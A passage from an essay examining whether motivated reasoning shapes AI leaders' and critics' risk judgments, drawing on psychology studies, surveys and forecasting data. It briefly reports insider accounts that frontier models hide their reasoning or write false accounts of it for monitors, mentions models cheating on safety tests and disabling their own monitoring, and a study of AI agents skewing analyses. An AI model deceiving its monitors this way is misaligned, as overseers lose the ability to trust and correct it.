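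Their second experiment bears more directly on the promises of AI leaders. About 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read short passages about only the risks or only the benefits of each technology and rated both again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had read nothing about benefits. Many students didn't follow the pattern. The passages moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time, and in those cases the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time.

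Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that the passages did not address.

| What people read | Rating they had read nothing about | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
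| The risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

The habit in the first row is the most direct way for a utopian promise to lead people to accept a danger. An expected-value calculation needs separate estimates of the benefit and the risk, but this habit lets one influence the other. In the earlier example of a catastrophe ten times as bad as the benefits are good, the highest acceptable risk was about 9 percent, so a voter who puts the risk at 12 percent should refuse the gamble. If she learns that the benefits would be 20 percent larger, the limit rises to 10.7 percent and she should still refuse. But if the good news also makes the risk feel more like 10 percent, she will accept because she has counted the promise twice, as a larger benefit and as a lower risk.

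The effect also works in reverse, and more strongly. People who read that the risks were high lowered their benefit ratings by a full point, so someone frightened by talk of extinction may dismiss a plausible cure. Learning that the benefits were low did not make people think the technology more dangerous (second row), so critics of AI hype who show that AI won't cure cancer may not make the public more worried about superintelligence.

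Efendic and colleagues caution that neither their experiment nor the original proved that feelings cause the link. Some readers may also have reasoned sensibly from the passage on nuclear power's high benefits, which mentioned that it already supplied a substantial part of America's electricity. They could fairly infer that a technology so widely used had passed some safety tests, but nobody can infer that about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

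### When rivals' denial makes the truth harder to face

The economist Roland Bénabou offers a reason why denial might spread through a whole industry. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, assumes that people feel hope or dread about the future before it arrives, and that this gives them a motive to ignore bad news. Each member of a group decides whether to work on a project, and receives

θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × average work of the others]

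Here θ is the project's value, which is negative if the project does harm, and α is the weight of a person's own work. Everyone then sees the same warning that the project is harmful. Each person can accept the warning and stop, or explain it away and continue.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four AI companies are equally responsible for what happens, so α is a quarter. If all four build AI, each founder gains 10 points if it is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous. A founder who builds also loses 1 point for the effort. Before the warning, the founders were 80 percent sure that AI was safe. A point of hope or dread counts for three-tenths as much as a point of real gain or loss.

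A founder who carries on after the warning actually loses 3.5 points, 1 from his effort and 2.5 from his own company's share of the harm. Whether the comfort of denial outweighs that loss for him depends on his rivals.

| | Rivals face the warning and stop | Rivals deny it and build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| His feelings if he faces it | 0 | −2.25 |
| His feelings if he denies it | +3 | +1.8 |
| Emotional gain from denial | 3 | 4.05 |
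| Real cost of denial | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Better choice for him | Face it | Deny it |

When the rivals stop, the founder can face the truth without fear because nobody is building the dangerous machine. When they carry on, facing the truth means accepting that three other companies may ruin him and that he can't prevent it. Denial brings him less hope in that case because a founder who habitually denies bad news can't fully trust his own optimism. Either pattern can therefore last once everyone has settled into it. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion". It applies only if the others' denial does harm. If the project were still mildly useful after the bad news, the others' optimism would improve everyone's prospects and make the news easier to accept.

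He also shows that staff tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because leaders' decisions affect staff more than the other way round. In this example, founders would stop denying the warning if each of them stood to lose 18 points in a disaster instead of 10. But when people's fates are more closely tied, a worse threat can push a realistic group into denial.

Bénabou's evidence comes mostly from outside technology. In one experiment he cites, people assigned to buy or sell at a future price predicted prices that suited them, even though they earned money for accuracy. In a study he also cites, managers who packaged mortgages for investors before the 2008 crash were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the market. If they had only been deceiving their customers, they would have kept their own money out of housing.

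An AI race has the features Bénabou considers most dangerous: a new technology with a large upside, a possible disaster and no way for anyone to escape it. However, AI leaders discuss the disaster openly, so if they are denying anything, it is probably how hard alignment is or how little time they have. A founder might also carry on despite seeing the risk clearly, because he thinks his rivals will build the machine whatever he does. Their behaviour then changes his plans but not his estimate of the risk, whereas in Bénabou's model other people's behaviour changes both.

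In the model, a whole group can switch quickly from denial to realism. Something like that may have happened in September 2026, when rival executives quickly endorsed Amodei's call for slower development. But they would have done the same if they had long wanted to slow down but couldn't do it alone, or if they thought agreeing would look good.

### Carrying on with a clear conscience

Underestimating the risk can't explain everyone's behaviour. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 25 percent, and he still builds AI. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people violate their own moral standards without feeling guilty, and called this moral disengagement. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a higher purpose, compare it with something worse, spread the responsibility so widely that nobody bears much of it, or blame the victims.

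In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues put students in charge of punishing other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were fake. The students chose stronger shocks when the experimenters said they would average each choice with those of other supervisors, so that no student was responsible alone. They also chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the victims in degrading terms.

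Bandura's patterns are easy to find in the debate about AI. Schmidt excused the climate harm of data centers by pointing to the good that AI would do later. A founder who says that a rival would build superintelligence anyway spreads the responsibility, and Andreessen shifts all the guilt to those who want delay by calling delay murder. But fitting one of these patterns doesn't make an argument an excuse. A surgeon also justifies a wound by the cure that will follow, and she is usually right. Whether the builders should feel guilty depends on the size of the benefits and the risk, and on whether anyone gave them permission.

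### Who takes the job

A simpler explanation for optimism inside AI companies is that optimists are more likely to work there. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and half put it at 30 percent. If a fifth of the first group and a twentieth of the second join AI companies, and their salaries don't change anyone's mind, the companies' staff will still put the risk at 10 percent on average, while the other researchers will put it at almost 19 percent.

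Psychologists can rule out the possibility that people chose a side they already believed in by assigning sides at random. *More Than a Feelin'* describes a study of law students in mock appeals who didn't choose their side, yet came to believe that both the evidence and the moral value of the arguments strongly supported it. So taking a side can be enough to change what people believe. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a job changed people's beliefs or attracted people who already held them. Nobody has assigned researchers to AI companies at random, and Bénabou's mortgage managers may have gone into mortgages because they already believed in housing.

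Selection could also make people at AI companies more worried than the rest of the world, since some founders started their companies partly out of concern about the dangers. Surveys of AI researchers can help establish who is more optimistic, but they can't show why on their own.

If selection is the whole explanation, the builders are not guilty of motivated reasoning, but their estimates may still be too low. If five equally careful teams estimate a risk that is really 15 percent, each with an independent error that is typically about 5 points in either direction, the lowest estimate will average about 9 percent. If any team can go ahead without the others, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to do so. This problem, which Bostrom and two colleagues named the "unilateralist's curse", can arise without greed, hope or dishonesty.

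## How motivated reasoning could be detected in judgments about AI

The builders of AI and their critics have read many of the same safety reports and still disagree about the danger. Their disagreement isn't evidence of bias, because two people can reason honestly from the same evidence and reach very different conclusions. The fact that a belief suits the person who holds it isn't evidence of bias by itself either.

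### One report, two honest readers

Political scientists met this problem when they studied why Americans disagree about climate change. Many had assumed that people reject climate science because it clashes with their politics. Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that the evidence fits equally well with another explanation, that people may be trying to form accurate beliefs but differ in which sources they find credible.

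Suppose a new AI model passes a safety test, and an engineer and a critic each update their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their prior odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a dangerous model would pass divided by the chance that a safe one would.

| | Engineer | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of danger before the test | 10% | 50% |
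| Chance that a safe model passes | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 30% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| Chance of danger after the test | 3.6% | 51% |

The engineer thinks the test catches most dangerous models. The critic thinks a dangerous model would recognize the test and behave perfectly, while a safe one might fail through clumsiness. Both calculate correctly from their assumptions, yet a report that a model passed reassures the engineer and slightly alarms the critic.

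Now add an executive who would put the danger at 50 percent if he had nothing to gain. Without his noticing, his hopes divide the odds by nine, so he starts at 10 percent. If he trusts the test as much as the engineer does, he also ends at 3.6 percent. In logarithms, an honest reader calculates

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

and the executive subtracts log 9 from the right-hand side. Nobody who sees only his answers can tell whether that log 9 comes from a wish or from an honest difference in his starting point. Little (2025), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proved a general version of this. In a standard model of people who want both to be right and to believe something pleasant, every biased person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. So a critic can't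 convict the executive by watching how he responds to news. A defender can't acquit him either by showing that his beliefs would be reasonable for somebody with different assumptions.

Some differences in assumptions come from what people know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least worried about catastrophe also tended to know least about safety research. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that even an AI built to make paperclips would try to keep itself running. An expert's failure to consider an argument they have never heard is not evidence of motivated reasoning.

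### Changing the motive while holding the evidence fixed

Experimenters can get around the problem by choosing evidence that shouldn't change an unbiased person's beliefs. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, first asked people to guess a figure, such as one about crime, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher, or that it was lower, without knowing whether the source was truthful. Since they thought both equally likely, an unbiased person would learn nothing about the source from either message. But people trusted messages more when they suited their politics, on seven topics including immigration, climate change and gun laws.

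An AI company could test its own staff for motivated reasoning by asking them to estimate, for instance, how often its models tried to cheat in last year's safety tests, and then telling each of them that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate. If staff with large shareholdings trusted "lower" more than "higher", different starting beliefs couldn't explain it, because each person was told only how the figure compared with their own estimate.

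Another method is to vary the order in which people receive information, as Babcock and her colleagues did in the motorcycle lawsuit. Someone who combines evidence properly reaches the same conclusion whichever piece comes first. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) applied this method to real American ballot proposals and got two quite different results.

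In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans read a reason for or against each proposal and learned which party's politicians supported it. Participants leaned heavily towards their own party's position, but it made no difference whether they learned that position before or after reading the reason. Little and Nunnari therefore found no sign that party loyalty had distorted their reading. In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, those who argued for the proposal were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. The difference was nearly 12 percent among people who knew their side from the start.

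If the same holds for AI, the worry is about people who argue about it for a living, and a programmer who merely works for an AI company may read the evidence fairly. But extending a finding about ballot proposals to AI is a large step. The order test also can't detect a wish that has already shaped someone's starting belief but doesn't affect how he reads new evidence, as the two authors acknowledge.

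### Signs to look for outside the laboratory

No experiment can randomly assign motives to founders, so outsiders have to look for signs of motivated reasoning. The first six signs in the table count against a person and the last counts in their favour, but all of them can mislead.

| Sign | Data needed | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views shift when a person joins a company, leaves it or can sell shares | Dated estimates from before and after | News arrived at the same time, or the change of view came first |
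| Stricter scrutiny of unwelcome evidence | Reactions to the same evidence under different labels | One source may really deserve more trust |
| Private views differ from public ones | Internal messages or anonymous surveys | People also keep quiet out of tact or legal duty |
| Past forecasts err in one direction | A complete list of forecasts, with dates and probabilities | One surprise can spoil many forecasts at once |
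| Low risk estimates always go with high benefit estimates | Many separate estimates by the same person | Some systems really are both safe and useful |
| Refusal to say what would change one's mind | Written answers given in advance | The decisive evidence might come only after a disaster |
| Costly action against interest | What the action cost, and what it gained | The action may be good publicity |

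### Do people in industry see less danger?

If working for a company makes people optimistic, researchers in industry should be more hopeful about AI than those at universities. In the available surveys, they are slightly more hopeful. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Of those at private companies, 54 percent were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 45 percent of those at colleges and universities. Only about 210 respondents worked for companies, so given sampling error alone, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

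The gap was wider on a question about the companies themselves. Sixty percent of respondents at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. People in industry have a stake in that answer, but they also know more about how companies behave, so the survey can't show whether their greater confidence comes from bias or knowledge. Only 12 percent of the people on the researchers' list responded.

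Researchers in industry and academia differ even less about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Asked about a world in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, industry researchers gave a median 12.75 percent chance of an extremely good outcome, and academics gave 10 percent. Both groups gave a median 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the same for human extinction or something similarly severe. The industry researchers therefore expected slightly more good but no less harm, whereas the affect heuristic would lead people who expect more good to expect less harm. But "industry" here includes people at any firm that employs AI researchers, most of whom would gain little if OpenAI succeeded.

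The people with the most to gain from AI give some of the higher estimates of its risk. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned chances of doom of about 10 to 25 percent. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 points. The founders may mean something broader by doom, and they may like to describe their products as powerful. Even so, anyone who accuses them of talking themselves into low estimates has to explain why those estimates are several times higher than the estimates of people with nothing to sell. If the founders deceive themselves, it is more likely about whether their own companies reduce the danger.

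Expert panels contain few people from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk, and just 9 said they worked for one. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, started a larger panel in 2025 with 339 experts, 76 of them from the AI industry. In the panel's first rounds, the institute found no systematic differences among the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists.

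To separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it, researchers would have to follow the same people as their stakes change. They could have done this during Anthropic's share sale by asking its staff for their estimates in October and again in December, after trading had begun on 19 November. Comparing only those two sets of estimates would have misled, because Alpöge released the Riemann proof the day after trading began, and that might have changed anybody's mind about AI. OpenAI's staff saw the same news without a share sale, so researchers could have used them as a comparison group.

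Departures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. A researcher who leaves and then gives darker warnings may have escaped an influence on his judgment, or he may have left because he was already worried. He may also have left for several reasons. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who left in February partly to write poetry.

### Stricter scrutiny of unwelcome results

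Researchers can test whether people examine unwelcome evidence more harshly by showing them identical evidence under different labels. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) ran this test on four AI agents with invented data. In one task, the agents analysed 20,000 health records to decide whether something caused throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the records labelled the suspected cause as alcohol, an unnamed exposure or Covid vaccination. Yang had measured the agents' beliefs beforehand. Over 1,800 runs in medicine, elections and military forecasting, the agents most often answered "yes" when the label matched what they already thought likely.

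Yang doesn't treat that as proof of motivated reasoning, since an honest analyst also relies on what she knew before. Proof would have to show that the analysis itself was skewed. In the medical task, some agents ran more analyses or chose a different statistical method when the label clashed with their beliefs. Researchers could use the same design on people. They could give safety reviewers the same log of AI misbehaviour, attribute it to the reviewers' own company, to a rival or to nobody, and record which checks the reviewers asked for.

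George Borjas and Nate Breznau studied human researchers this way in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026). They reanalysed an experiment in which 158 social scientists in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy before they began. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, largely because they chose different methods. Other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction.

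However, when Breznau and a large group of colleagues first published the experiment in 2022, they reported that researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted their results. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the average effect can be small even when results vary enormously. But the disagreement shows how much the measured size of a bias depends on who measures it. Safety researchers have at least as much freedom in their methods, since they choose which tests to run and what counts as a failure.

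The best evidence on how money affects judgment comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27 percent more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

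The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were more often blinded, meaning that patients or doctors didn't know who was getting which treatment. If money biased the results, it probably did so less visibly, for example because companies compared the new drug with a weak rival or left a disappointing study unpublished. Alternatively, companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. An AI company that publishes a careful safety test could likewise mislead through its choice of test, and a reader who checked only the quality of the work would miss the problem.

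There is no comparable review for AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences and found that 12 percent of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Companies may simply fund good teams, and citation rates don't show whether a paper's findings suit its funder.

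Gnewuch and Ruas also cite a finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. The papers surveyed would make a good sample for the missing study. Readers who couldn't see the authors' names would rate how favourable each paper was to the industry, and researchers would then compare the ratings of papers with and without such ties.

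### What employees say when it could cost them

Private documents can expose dishonesty much better than motivated reasoning, because a person who has deceived himself says the same thing in private as in public. If Amodei's private messages matched his speeches about curing disease, that would clear him of lying, but he might still want the cures so much that he overestimates their likelihood.

Employees' private views are still useful, because they show what people with inside knowledge and a stake in the company believe when they aren't speaking for it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen sources of the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the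 public ones and have been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

What the sources said is partly testimony against interest, because a company that can't release its best product earns less and its employees' shares lose value. Their claim that the company can't control its models deserves extra trust, since investors may not like hearing it. The same trust doesn't extend to their claim that the models are far stronger than anything on sale, which may please investors.

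The article doesn't show how common these doubts are. Its two dozen sources are a tiny part of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist. Anonymity protected the sources from punishment, which made it easier to be frank, but they also risked less by speaking, so their testimony is weaker evidence of conviction. An anonymous survey of all staff would be much better evidence of how common the doubts are.

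The companies didn't deny that such debates exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

Some employees have made similar statements under their own names. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who quit in September, had also worked at OpenAI, and he said that its staff hadn't taken in what was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow down automated AI development.

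The employees disagree about their leaders. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both accounts could be right if executives worry about AI in general but are too confident about their own company's models. A survey could check this by asking staff at every level how dangerous they think AI is and, separately, how dangerous they think their employer's next model is.

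The testimony counts against the idea that motivated reasoning blinds everyone who receives a salary and shares. But it also makes it a little more likely that executives are deceiving themselves, since the people who work closest to the models think their leaders are making a mistake. The employees might be the ones who are wrong, though.

### Forecasts that err in one direction

A forecaster who gives ten predictions an 80 percent chance of coming true should be wrong about twice. If the events are independent and his probabilities are sound, he has only about a 3 percent chance of being wrong five or more times. When all the wrong predictions made his company look good, people can reasonably suspect motivated reasoning. A critic needs every forecast the person made to show this, because anyone with a long career has probably made five embarrassing ones. Few executives state probabilities,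 so nobody can score most of their promises.

Even a record of judgments that mostly favor one side doesn't prove motivated reasoning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the others were mostly specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent.

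By 2025 the answers to some of the shorter-range questions were known, and both groups had badly underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of about 10 percent, and the specialists about 25 percent. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. Most superforecasters had nothing to gain from slow progress in AI, yet they erred in the same direction on all these questions because progress in general was faster than they expected.

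The institute also found little correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought extinction was. So a good record of predicting AI's abilities is little reason to trust someone's forecast of whether AI will kill everyone.

### Estimates that mirror each other, and minds that won't change

If someone's risk estimates are low wherever his benefit estimates are high, an observer may suspect the affect heuristic. Amodei would pass this test easily, because he expects both enormous benefits and a serious risk of catastrophe.

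The choice of questions can create or hide the pattern, though. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes how two unrelated traits can seem negatively correlated when a sample leaves out the cases that have neither. Pollsters seldom ask about uses of AI that are both harmless and pointless. If they ask only about uses that are notably risky or useful, the less risky ones will tend to be the useful ones, even if risk and usefulness are unrelated across all uses of AI.

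Selection can also make perceived risk and benefit rise together. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated possible developments such as AI deciding who gets hired or AI destroying humanity. Among 13 of the developments they disliked most, the ones they thought riskier received somewhat better ratings for benefit (a correlation of about 0.55). People can dislike a development because it seems very risky or because it seems quite useless, so the less risky ones on a list of dislikes are likely to seem less useful. A fair test would ask the same person about a wide range of systems chosen in advance.

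Asking people what would change their minds can also help reveal motivated reasoning. Someone who wants the truth should be able to name a result that would count against his view. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Different starting beliefs can persist most easily on questions about the future and about causes.

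This test can be easier to apply to one guest than to another. Yann LeCun argued that new AI techniques spread through the industry quickly, so nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long. One company with a lasting lead would be evidence against him. Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. No number of safe years could refute that, because the next year might be different. His claim is harder to test because it's about a guarantee, so the difficulty isn't evidence about his motives.

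The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spend about two months debating and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe to humanity by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. Both sides named events that would change their estimates, but even the best of these would have closed only a small part of the gap. Both were willing to consider evidence but expected most of the important evidence to come later.

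### Actions that cost something

A company that gives up money for safety is more believable than one that only promises to. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was delaying a valuable product that it already had ready.

The delay is stronger evidence of sincere caution if OpenAI gave up a lot by waiting. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. By then it had begun training a more powerful model. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast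 and governments that their models were safe. A company in that position could briefly delay a release out of sincere caution, for good publicity, or for both reasons.

A resignation can cost an employee money too, but outsiders need to know the terms to judge how much. An employee who leaves before his shares vest can give up a fortune, while one who leaves afterwards may keep everything and gain an audience. To judge a company's delay, an investigator would want to know how many months it waited, how much revenue it lost, and whether rivals overtook it in that time. A delay that let a rival win a large customer would be much better evidence than one that nobody noticed.

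Personal sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than of good judgment. A founder who has deceived himself about the danger of AI may still give up a great deal for what he believes.

### A study that would settle more

Researchers could learn much more by registering forecasts from people with known stakes and scoring those forecasts over several years. They would recruit staff at the leading AI companies and similar researchers who have no shares in them. An independent body would record what each person stood to gain, including when they could sell their shares. It would keep each forecast sealed until its question resolved, because employees of a listed company could otherwise reveal secrets that affect its share price.

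Every three months, participants would estimate the probabilities of events that could happen within two years. Some events would be bad for the companies, such as a model disabling its own monitoring. Others would be good for them, such as an AI-designed drug passing phase III trials. A third set would be about AI but neither good nor bad for the companies. The invented results below show what a bias would look like.

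| Type of event | How often it happened | Average forecast by staff with shares | Average forecast by outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad for the companies | 20% | 12% | 21% |
| Good for the companies | 30% | 41% | 31% |
| Neutral | 25% | 25% | 26% |

In this example, the staff are as accurate as anyone on neutral questions and make mistakes only on questions where they have something to gain or lose. General optimism about AI couldn't easily explain this pattern if the neutral questions also depended on how fast AI improves.

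The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, would barely reveal the problem. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always said 12 percent for events that happen 20 percent of the time would average 0.166, while someone who correctly said 20 percent would average 0.160. Researchers should therefore also record the direction of each error.

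The study would be feasible. If people's average forecasts typically differ by 15 points, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap between staff and outsiders. Comparing either group with what happened is harder. With 40 independent events that each have a 20 percent chance, luck alone would typically move the share that happen by about 6 points. That luck affects both groups equally, so comparing staff with outsiders is more reliable.

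A difference between the groups could still reflect who chooses to work where. Researchers would therefore check whether people's errors change once they can sell their shares or after they leave the company. They could also promise some of the outsiders, chosen at random, a bonus tied to an AI company's share price. Half of those people would learn about the bonus before reading the evidence and half afterwards, as in Little and Nunnari's experiment. The bonus would be tiny compared with a founder's fortune, but this test could show that a stake causes the bias.

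The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already includes people from industry who make repeated forecasts, so recording their shareholdings would be an easy first step. This wouldn't help with the largest question, the risk of extinction, because nobody can score a forecast of it. It would also be more informative about employees as a group than about any one leader. Anthropic has only seven founders, but they could learn something about their own judgment by writing down now what they expect AI to cure and what they expect to go wrong, with dates and probabilities.

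## The same charge turned on the critics

Self-interest and wishful thinking can distort a critic's judgment as well as a founder's. Defenders of fast development say that many critics give real benefits too little weight because they dislike change or gain from pessimism. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting what people say about AI, names four common narratives: Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. The complaint about neglected benefits fits Denial best, since people who predict doom usually expect AI to be extremely capable.

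### Preferring things as they are

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a study of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group received. In that second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one. Some customers may have adapted to their service, for instance by buying a generator, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

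Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. They ask someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is the best one. Few levels can be a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the world were already at one. If she has no explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

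One of Bostrom and Ord's examples is lifespan. In a report, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about the effects of much longer lives, but said it would not favour shortening the present average. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should give the public an argument that today's maximum lifespan is about right. Critics of AI who say that nobody should want to live to 150 should do the same.

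The test gives a less clear result for AI itself. Here the quantity is the ability of the best AI systems, and we can ask a critic who opposes any further improvement whether the world should go back to the systems of 2022. If he says yes, he passes, because he isn't defending the present level. If he says no, he has to explain what is special about it.

The critic might answer that the next steps are riskier than the last ones, and Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer as legitimate. Suppose each improvement does 1 point of good and a catastrophe would do 10,000 points of harm. If an improvement adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is 0.01 points and the critic should welcome it. If the next improvement adds a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected harm is 10 points and he should refuse it. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less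 decisive for very large changes, and superintelligence would be one.

They have a second version, the double reversal test, that is meant to take such answers into account. For AI, it might start with an earthquake that destroys the main chip factories. AI would get worse, but engineers find better algorithms that exactly make up the loss. Years later new factories open, and AI will become much more capable unless governments stop it. Anyone who welcomed the algorithms and would now let the factories run has, in effect, accepted more capable AI. Most people would probably let them run if the improvement was modest. Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban, would presumably shut them, so even the double test doesn't show that he is inconsistent.

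Builders can fail the test too. An executive who thinks slower development would lead to more deaths and faster development would be reckless has to explain why competition happens to have produced exactly the right speed. Amodei has called for slower development, so he doesn't have this problem.

### Omission bias and the patients nobody counts

Omission bias is a preference for harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill. On average, people would accept only about half as many deaths from the vaccine as from the flu. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that flaws in the questions had exaggerated the effect.

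Someone with this bias would demand too much safety from AI and too little from delay. But some reluctance to risk other people's lives isn't a bias. Bostrom and Ord use the term only where no moral rule against the action presumably applies, and Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk is such a rule.

Drug regulation offers the best-documented precedent for deaths from delay. Beta blockers lower the risk of dying after a heart attack, and European doctors had several of them years before American doctors did. The FDA first approved one for this use, timolol, in November 1981. The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna estimated that a seven-year wait had caused as many as 119,000 American deaths, or 17,000 a year. That is probably too high, because much of the wait was spent finding out whether the drugs worked. The large Norwegian trial that showed timolol's benefit came out only in April 1981.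 Practolol, an early beta blocker, also turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Later evidence supports the defenders more strongly. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up its decisions. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that the faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. So the old pace had been too slow. Few people had noticed because deaths for lack of an unapproved drug don't make the news.

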